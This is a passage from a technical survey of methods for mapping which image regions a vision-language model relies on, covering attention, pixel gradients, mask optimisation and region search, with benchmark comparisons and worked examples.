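| LLaVA-1.5, gradient at the pixels | 42.41 | 45.03 | 46.07 |
| InstructBLIP, relative attention | 35.60 | 38.74 | 42.41 |
| InstructBLIP, gradient-weighted attention | 35.60 | 42.41 | 37.70 |
| InstructBLIP, gradient at the pixels | 35.60 | 42.41 | 37.17 |

For LLaVA-1.5 with relative attention, blocks add 28 correct answers, too many to be due to chance. InstructBLIP's differences come from 7 to 10 questions each, and with 191 questions every score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is uncertain whether blocks harm InstructBLIP's gradient-based maps.

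There is a plausible reason why they might. The gradient-based maps use s, the log-probability of the most likely first token of the answer, and each block has its own. If p is that token's probability and z its logit, then

∂s/∂z = 1 − p.

The model may be confident in the block that contains the object, with p = 0.95 and a gradient of 0.05. In a block of empty pavement, it may be unsure, with p = 0.3 and a gradient of 0.7. All else being equal, the empty block's map is then 14 times as bright. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the decline, but this effect would also fit the LLaVA-1.5 results, where blocks helped gradient-weighted attention only half as much as relative attention.

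Attention weights have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the image receives 20 percent of the attention in each of the six passes. The joined map then totals 1.2, and a block of empty sky contributes as much as the block with the object. In a tiled model, all the tiles share the attention in a single pass, so an irrelevant tile can receive almost none. Relative attention reduces the problem for blocks, because attention that is the same for the question and the generic prompt becomes 1 in every block.

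Separate passes also perform a different computation from the one that produced the original answer. The encoder processes each block without the rest of the scene, and the language model generates a separate answer for each block, which may be wrong or meaningless. A joined map therefore combines explanations of six separate answers. It can locate the object very well, as the 62.30 percent shows, but it does not reveal what the model relied on when it answered from the whole image.

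An experiment in *Focus, Don't Prune* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much difference separate encoding can make. The method arranges the visual tokens in a grid, slides a window over it and selects the regions that best match the question. It then encodes those regions again on their own, to remove information from the rest of the image, and passes only the new tokens to the language model.

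On questions about infographics, this raised LLaVA-NeXT's score from 0.255 to 0.302, where 1 means that every answer matches the reference text. The same method lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 0.740 to 0.714 on the infographic questions and from 0.778 to 0.672 on questions about multi-page documents. Kwon and colleagues also reduced the number of tokens and sometimes selected the wrong region, so context accounts for only part of these changes. Still, a model's answer about a region can depend on whether the encoder processed that region together with the rest of the image.

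### Agents that crop images themselves

Some recent agents choose their own crops while answering. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two such agents to answer questions about photographs of tens of megapixels. The agent first receives a shrunken copy. It can then specify a box, which a tool cuts out of the full-resolution file and resizes to the same pixel budget. Mapping scores back to the photograph requires the box and scale of every crop.

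Suppose the photograph measures 7,200 by 4,800 pixels and the first view 1,152 by 768, a reduction by a factor of 6.25. The agent specifies a box from x = 640 to 704 and y = 320 to 368 in the first view. In the original, the box spans x = 4,000 to 4,400 and y = 2,000 to 2,300. The tool enlarges the crop by a factor of 2.56, to 1,024 by 768 pixels. If each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, as in Qwen3.5, the crop has 32 columns and 24 rows of tokens.

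A position u in the resized crop corresponds to x = x₀ + u/s in the original, where x₀ is the left edge of the box and s is the enlargement factor. Counting from 0, token 300 is in row 9, column 12, so its left edge is at 4,000 + 384/2.56 = 4,150 and its top edge is at 2,000 + 288/2.56 = 2,112.5. It covers 12.5 by 12.5 pixels of the photograph. If the agent draws its next box on the crop instead of the first view, the corners of that box need the same conversion first.

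A token in the first view covers 200 by 200 pixels, 256 times the area of a crop token. In the earlier example with tiles and a thumbnail, the ratio was only 6. This large ratio makes a combined map of little use. If the crop receives half of the attention, half of the map's total falls on 0.35 percent of the photograph, and everything else looks black. Showing each view in its own panel, with the crops outlined on the first view, is clearer.

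Lin and colleagues show only the last crop and colour it by the final reply's relative attention. This leaves out the earlier views, which usually remain in the sequence, and the text the agent wrote after each zoom. If the agent has already written down the number on a sign, such as "42", it can copy the number from that text into the final reply with little attention to the crop. Computing token scores for the point where "42" first appears may then be better. The box coordinates are also output tokens, so one can map their scores onto the first view to study why the agent zoomed in there.

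As on TextVQA, a model can answer wrongly even when the bright spot is in the right place. Lin and colleagues describe a photograph of a woman holding up a TV remote. DeepEyes, an earlier agent, zoomed in on the whole remote and then wrote that the image confirmed it was a smartphone. When given the same crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote".

Their training experiments are consistent with this. They tested agents on sets of three versions of a photograph that differ only in one small object, and counted a set as solved if all three answers were correct. Their 9B agent solved 63.3 percent of the sets at the largest input size it accepts. A version trained without a reward for solving whole sets solved 58.7 percent but zoomed in on the object just as often, so a map of where the two agents zoomed would not show the difference.

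## Measuring influence on pixels directly

A mapping script for a tiled model needs the token order, the padding and the scale of every view, and a script for a resampler must estimate W again for each image. Two approaches avoid this work. One differentiates the answer's log-probability with respect to the pixels. The other alters some pixels, reruns the model and records how the answer's probability changes. Both treat everything between image and answer as a single function, so neither needs to match tokens to image locations.

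### Gradients through the connector

Let x be the pixels, vⱼ the patch features, zᵢ the visual tokens and s the log-probability of the answer. By the chain rule,

∂s/∂x = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂vⱼ/∂x)ᵀ (∂zᵢ/∂vⱼ)ᵀ ∂s/∂zᵢ.

The last factor measures how sensitive the answer is to token i. The middle factor describes how token i depends on patch feature j, as W does elsewhere. For a token that averages four patches, this factor is the identity matrix divided by four. For a query token, it covers every layer of the Q-Former, including the exchange of content between queries. Backpropagation multiplies the factors from right to left without computing the full middle matrix. This method works for any connector trained by gradient descent, because such a connector must be differentiable.

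The gradient also continues through the encoder, whereas products of attention maps stop there. If a register token in an empty corner summarises a dog, part of the gradient flows back to the dog's pixels. In InstructBLIP, query tokens can also contain content from the question. That content correctly gets no pixel gradient, because the question does not depend on the image.

In a tiled model, each pixel affects the answer through both its tile and the thumbnail, and the chain rule adds the two effects. Suppose a photograph of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels is cut into nine full-resolution tiles, and each thumbnail pixel is the average of nine original pixels. If s has a gradient of 0.02 at a tile pixel and 0.09 at the corresponding thumbnail pixel, the gradient at the original pixel is 0.02 + 0.09/9 = 0.03. The chain rule determines how to combine the gradients, so there is no need to choose between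 a sum and a maximum, and the division by nine keeps the thumbnail from being overcounted. However, the two terms can cancel. If the thumbnail gradient were −0.18, the total would be zero and the pixel would look irrelevant, although both views mattered. Computing the two terms separately keeps such pixels from being overlooked.

The script has to reproduce the model's resizing exactly. When shrinking an image by a factor of three, many image libraries average all nine pixels in each three-by-three block. Plain bilinear interpolation without that averaging reads only the centre pixel of each block, so one pixel in nine receives the whole gradient and the map becomes a grid of dots. The gradient also misses the effects of discrete choices. If a model prunes tokens, for example, the gradient is computed with the kept tokens fixed, so it leaves out any effect a pixel has on which tokens are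 kept.

### A pixel gradient for cropping

Zhang and colleagues include a pixel-gradient method in their cropping experiments. For the most likely first token of the answer, they compute the gradient of s at every pixel and use its length over the three colour channels as the pixel's importance. This discards the gradient's sign.

The raw map is often bright in areas of constant colour, such as a blue sky. To suppress these areas, they apply a 3 by 3 high-pass filter to the image, which leaves mainly edges, and then a 3 by 3 median filter to remove specks. They threshold the result at its median to get a binary mask, and multiply the gradient map by this mask. Finally, they average the masked map within each patch and choose a crop from the patch grid.

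With these crops, LLaVA-1.5's score on TextVQA rose from 47.80 to 51.67 and InstructBLIP's from 33.48 to 42.23. Crops based on attention maps improved both scores more. The gradient-based crops gave about half of relative attention's gain in LLaVA-1.5 and nearly three quarters of it in InstructBLIP, the model with the Q-Former. They did better than crops chosen with external tools, the best of which scored 49.42 for LLaVA-1.5 (with SAM) and 39.61 for InstructBLIP (with CLIP).

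The edge filter makes these figures hard to interpret because it is the same for every question about an image and favours printed text, which is what TextVQA asks about. On DocVQA, where nearly the whole page is text, InstructBLIP's score fell slightly, from 9.20 to 8.99. The filter may also remove real sensitivity. Darcet and colleagues found that encoders store summaries of the image in plain background patches, so an answer could well be sensitive to pixels in an empty sky. Discarding that sensitivity is sensible when finding a crop, but for an audit it is better to show the unfiltered map as well.

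The method took 2.36 seconds per question on a GPU for LLaVA-1.5, about twice as long as relative attention.

### Optimising a mask

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. If a photograph shows two identical stop signs and either is enough for the answer, a small change to one may have hardly any effect. Larger changes can reveal what the gradient misses, but there are so many possible changes that we need a way to search among them.

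Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, search by optimisation. They adapt IGOS++, a method for image classifiers, to models that generate text. A mask M with values between 0 and 1 covers the original image I and blends it with a blurred copy Ĩ:

Φ(M) = M ⊙ I + (1 − M) ⊙ Ĩ.

Where M is 1 the image stays sharp, and where M is 0 the viewer sees only the blur. The optimiser then minimises

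f(Φ(M)) − f(Φ(1 − M)) + g(M),

where f is the log-probability of the answer. The first term is deletion: blurring the important regions should make the answer unlikely. The second is insertion: those regions alone, on a blurred background, should make it likely. The important pixels are therefore those where M is close to 0, and the heatmap is 1 − M.

Suppose the answer "stop" has a probability of 0.9 on the full image and 0.1 on the blurred one. Blurring only the sign gives 0.1, and keeping only the sign sharp gives 0.8. For a mask over the sign, the first two terms therefore give ln 0.1 − ln 0.8 = −2.08. A mask over a patch of sky gives ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.20, so the optimiser selects the mask over the sign, which has the lower value.

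The penalty g keeps the blurred area small and the mask smooth, but allows larger jumps at edges in the image. It also contains a term that fades during the optimisation and is meant to keep the search out of poor local solutions. Removing that term worsened results on the MMVP benchmark and hardly changed them on two others. The mask usually has far fewer cells than the image has pixels, for example 32 by 32, so the map still has a grid. The user chooses the grid's size, which does not depend on the model's tokens.

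An answer contains many words that do not depend on the picture. In "the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci", the fragments after "Leon" are nearly certain even when the image is blurred. Xing and colleagues compute, for each token of the answer,

LLRₜ = log P(aₜ | earlier tokens, I) − log P(aₜ | earlier tokens, Ĩ),

and let f be the sum of log-probabilities over the tokens where this difference exceeds a threshold. They always leave out the first token, which often reacts strongly to the blur but mainly sets the structure of the sentence.

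### One mask for every view and encoder

Xing and colleagues apply the mask to the original image, before any cropping or encoding. Cambrian, one of the models they tested, combines four vision encoders, one of which is a convolutional network. All four receive the same masked image, and backpropagation adds up their contributions to the gradient at each cell of the mask. This avoids having to reconcile the encoders' different grids, which a token-based map would require.

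LLaVA-OneVision cuts images into crops using the libraries Pillow and NumPy, which gradients cannot pass through. Xing and colleagues therefore rewrote the cropping as tensor operations, so that the mask goes through the same steps as the image and each crop receives its own part of the mask. The optimiser changes the mask in the coordinates of the photograph, so there is no need to compute tile coordinates afterwards.

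Blurring an object in the photograph blurs it in both the tile and the thumbnail, so the heatmap does not show which view the model relied on. A modified version could test this by applying the mask to only the tiles or only the thumbnail.

### Results

Xing and colleagues evaluate their maps with deletion and insertion scores. For deletion, they replace pixels with their blurred versions in order of importance and measure the area under the curve of the answer's score, so lower is better. For insertion, they start with the blurred image and restore pixels in the same order, so higher is better. They rescale both scores using the values for the original and the fully blurred image.

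Each cell below gives deletion, then insertion.

| Model | Benchmark | Grad-CAM | T-MM | IIA | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMVP | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.366 / 0.811 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar | 0.689 / 0.372 | 0.869 / 0.283 | 0.333 / 0.870 | 0.292 / 0.953 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CV-Bench | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.869 / 0.461 | 0.457 / 0.884 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Bench | 0.685 / 0.379 | 0.808 / 0.378 | 0.371 / 0.824 | 0.358 / 0.864 |
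| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MMVP | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.528 / 0.589 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.305 / 0.778 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MMStar | 0.406 / 0.550 | 0.575 / 0.620 | 0.621 / 0.578 | 0.317 / 0.870 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | CV-Bench | 0.443 / 0.562 | 0.594 / 0.630 | 0.660 / 0.553 | 0.295 / 0.924 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-Bench | 0.334 / 0.549 | 0.589 / 0.655 | 0.541 / 0.612 | 0.301 / 0.803 |
| Cambrian-8B | MMVP | 0.416 / 0.513 | – | – | 0.375 / 0.657 |
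| Cambrian-8B | MMStar | 0.391 / 0.656 | – | – | 0.334 / 0.860 |
| Cambrian-8B | CV-Bench | 0.471 / 0.599 | – | – | 0.340 / 0.849 |
| Cambrian-8B | LLaVA-Bench | 0.452 / 0.582 | – | – | 0.372 / 0.786 |

T-MM propagates relevance through attention layers, and IIA integrates gradients along the model's internal layers. Neither works on Cambrian, because some of its encoders are not transformers.

On LLaVA-1.5, which uses a single grid, IIA nearly matches the mask on MMVP, with 0.401 and 0.805 against 0.366 and 0.811. On LLaVA-OneVision it does much worse, with 0.576 and 0.551 against the mask's 0.305 and 0.778. This is consistent with the crops having spoiled IIA's geometry, but crops do not harm all internal methods equally, since Grad-CAM and T-MM improved from LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-OneVision on nearly every measure. Xing and colleagues also do not explain how they laid out the crops' tokens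 for the other methods, and a mistake there would have made those methods' results worse.

For these results, Xing and colleagues kept only samples where every model's answer clearly depended on the image, which left 35 percent of MMVP, 47 percent of MMStar and 34 percent of CV-Bench. The selection is reasonable, since the optimiser needs blurring the image to change the answer. But cases where blurring has little effect are common. For LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the probability of the answer by less than 30 percent on a quarter of MMVP's questions.

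With one mask, the optimisation took 7.4 seconds per sample on average. The original method, which uses separate masks for deletion and insertion, took 19.1 seconds but scored slightly better on most measures.

Xing and colleagues then used the maps to compare models. Changing the vision encoder altered the highlighted regions significantly (p = 0.0008), while changing the size of the language model did not (p = 0.121). The second result is weak evidence that size has no effect. The maps had a negative rank correlation with human attention, about −0.2 for both LLaVA models. Xing and colleagues argue, correctly, that a model need not rely on the regions people look at. Still, a negative value is surprising, and part of it may come from the flat areas of a sparse mask, where pixel ranks mean little.

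### Does the metric favour the method?

The method optimises nearly the same quantity it is scored on. Its objective has a deletion term and an insertion term, and the metric is the area under a deletion curve and an insertion curve, with the same blurred image as the baseline. IIA and Grad-CAM do not have this advantage, so the scores exaggerate the method's lead, although a low deletion score does mean that the highlighted pixels affect the answer.

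Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, re-tested the method under a different protocol, which averages probabilities over the answer without rescaling them. On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, the mask scored 0.770 for deletion and 0.772 for insertion, almost the same as the 0.775 and 0.776 of LLaVA-CAM, a gradient-based method. The difference stayed small when they counted only tokens that react to the image. In a test that resembles the objective much less, they also checked whether the highest point of the map fell inside the box of each object named in a caption.

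| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-4B | Seconds, LLaVA-1.5 | Memory (GB), LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 24.7% | 21.8% | 32.0% | 17.1 | 36.7 |
| Token Activation Map | 18.2% | 53.7% | 57.8% | 1.7 | 16.6 |
| Mask | 66.2% | 67.3% | 57.8% | 33.5 | 93.1 |
| EAGLE | 80.5% | 77.9% | 80.5% | 283.2 | 16.3 |

The mask beats or equals both methods that read the model's internal state, including the Token Activation Map of Li and colleagues. Chen and colleagues attribute the mask's good result to overly redundant maps. That explanation is puzzling, because the test considers only a map's highest point. This result is better evidence for mask optimisation than the deletion and insertion scores.

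These methods need far more computing resources than Xing and colleagues' figure suggests. For explanations of whole answers, Chen and colleagues measured 31 to 63 seconds and 20 to 97 gigabytes of memory, depending on the model and task. Much of this memory use is avoidable. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced it for LLaVA-1.5 from 93.9 to 18.9 gigabytes by engineering alone. *GLIMPSE* (2025) criticizes methods that perturb the input as impractical for long answers.

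### Searching without gradients

EAGLE, the method of Chen and colleagues, divides the image into about 64 regions of similar colour and adds them to an explanation one at a time, without using gradients. At each step it picks the region that most increases the sum of two scores: the probability of the answer when only the chosen regions are visible, and the drop in probability when they are hidden. Ordering 64 regions takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials, each with two runs of the model, so EAGLE needs minutes per image. It needs little memory because it stores nothing for backpropagation.

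The regions follow the picture, so the resulting map does not follow the token grid. The map cannot separate an object from its surroundings if the object is smaller than its region, and pooling limits resolution in the same way.

TRACE, by Gu and colleagues, searches for a fixed number of regions, k, instead of ranking them all. In each round it samples sets of k regions, keeps the sets that give the answer the highest probability, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. A set can therefore be kept because its regions matter together, even if none matters alone.

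They tested it on wrong yes-or-no answers about whether an object is present. The search looks for regions that make the correct answer likely, and the model then answers from those regions only. This corrected 94.4 percent of errors by Qwen2.5-VL-3B (255 of 270) and 96 percent by LLaVA-1.5-7B (288 of 300), compared with 72.6 and 70.3 percent for maps from mask optimisation. However, the search was given the correct answer and tried many images until the model produced it. The results therefore show that some selection of regions almost always flips the answer, but they don't establish whether the hidden regions caused the original mistake.

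### Combining maps from several grids

Another approach needs less compute. It keeps token scores but doesn't rely on a single grid. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) start from logit-lens scores. They observe that an object can straddle several token cells, which splits its evidence into fragments whose shape depends on where the cell boundaries lie.

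Their evidence recomposition makes copies of the image at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times its size. The model generates its answer from one anchor view. For each copy, they compute every visual token's score for the same output word, place the scores on that copy's grid and return the map to the original coordinates. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and average them:

A = (1/3)(A₁ + A₂ + A₃).

In Qwen2-VL, a token covers 28 pixels in each direction. In the copy scaled to 0.75, a token covers 37.3 pixels of the original image, and in the copy scaled to 0.5, it covers 56. Suppose a row of 112 pixels has evidence only between pixels 28 and 37, and at each of the three sizes the cell containing the evidence scores 1 and the others score 0. The average score is then 1 from 28 to 37.3, 2/3 from 0 to 28 and from 37.3 to 56, and 0 elsewhere. The full-size grid alone would highlight everything from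 28 to 56 equally.

The three grids together allow six independent patterns along this row, compared with four for the full-size grid alone. All of the gain comes from the copy at 0.75. The half-size copy only smooths the map, because its boundaries, at 56 and 112, coincide with boundaries of the full-size grid.

Shifting the image would add more. In Qwen2-VL, adding a 14-pixel margin moves the image by exactly one patch, so the patches contain nearly the same pixels but the connector merges them in different pairs. If only patch 2 carries evidence, it is merged with patch 3 in the original and with patch 1 after the shift. Averaging the two attribution maps gives 1 at patch 2 and 1/2 at patches 1 and 3, which locates the evidence to within one patch. Liang and colleagues used rescaled copies and did not report shifts. For LLaVA-1.5, rescaling alone would achieve little because the software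 enlarges smaller copies back to 336 pixels, so a smaller copy needs padding around it.

The complete system also subtracts a pattern estimated from the preceding words, and this second step accounts for much of the improvement. On COCO captions, the scores were:

| Method | Object overlap, Qwen2-VL-2B | Combined score, Qwen2-VL-2B | Object overlap, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Combined score, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
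| Neither step | 24.8 | 31.6 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Recomposition only | 25.8 | 36.7 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| Subtraction only | 27.1 | 41.8 | 28.0 | 42.2 |
| Both | 29.4 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 45.3 |

Object overlap is the intersection-over-union between the map for an object's name and the object's outline. The combined score is also higher when maps for words like "the" stay dark. Recomposition raises object overlap by one to three points, with or without the subtraction, so grid boundaries seem to cause a modest part of the error in these maps.

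The complete system also did better on the deletion and insertion metrics, which it does not optimise. In Qwen2-VL-2B, blurring or otherwise replacing the 10 percent of pixels it ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the word by 1.21, compared with 0.94 for the Token Activation Map. The system took 1.93 seconds per sample, only 20 percent longer than the Token Activation Map.

Averaging removes peaks that appear in only one view and softens the blocks of any single grid, but it does not remove errors that all views share. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this for patterns unrelated to the target word, and it would also apply to a register that forms in the same patch of sky at every scale. Each view is rescaled to the same range, so a view in which the object is too small to recognise counts as much as one in which it is clear. The method also requires a grid for each view, so unlike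 pixel gradients and masks, it cannot help with a Q-Former.

### Noise, strange images and closed models

Zhang and colleagues needed a filter, which suggests that pixel gradients are noisy. Gu and colleagues go further and call gradients through the visual encoder "unreliable proxies" for causal influence. That seems too strong for mask optimisation, which uses gradients to find a mask but then tests it by altering the image. A misleading gradient can lead the search to a poor mask, but the test still measures that mask's real effect.

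The answer may change simply because an altered image is strange, since a photograph with sharp islands in a blur is unlike anything in the training data. Results also depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. On MMVP, Xing and colleagues' insertion score for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.811 with a blurred baseline, 0.696 with noise and 0.644 with a blank image. Blur looks most natural, but it preserves large shapes and colours. A blurred sky is still blue, so a map based on blurring will show the sky as irrelevant to the question "What colour is the sky?" Repeating the analysis with a second baseline is an easy way to find such cases.

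Perturbation does not guarantee a better ranking either, because the result also depends on how a method chooses and combines its alterations. Yuan and colleagues compared methods for scoring tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B. On the image tokens of MMStar, the perturbation-based ReAGent had an insertion score of 0.505. AttnLRP, which propagates relevance through the network, scored higher, at 0.563.

Developers of closed models do not release the weights, so outsiders cannot compute pixel gradients or optimised masks. Chen and colleagues describe EAGLE as a black-box method, but it needs the probability of a chosen word given a fixed beginning of the answer, which a commercial service may not provide. It would also need about 4,000 requests per map. If a service returns only text, one can still cover each region in turn and repeat the question. This takes 64 requests for 64 regions, plus repeats if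 the answers vary by chance. The map is coarse and misses objects that appear twice, but making it requires no knowledge of the model's connector, tiles or tokens.
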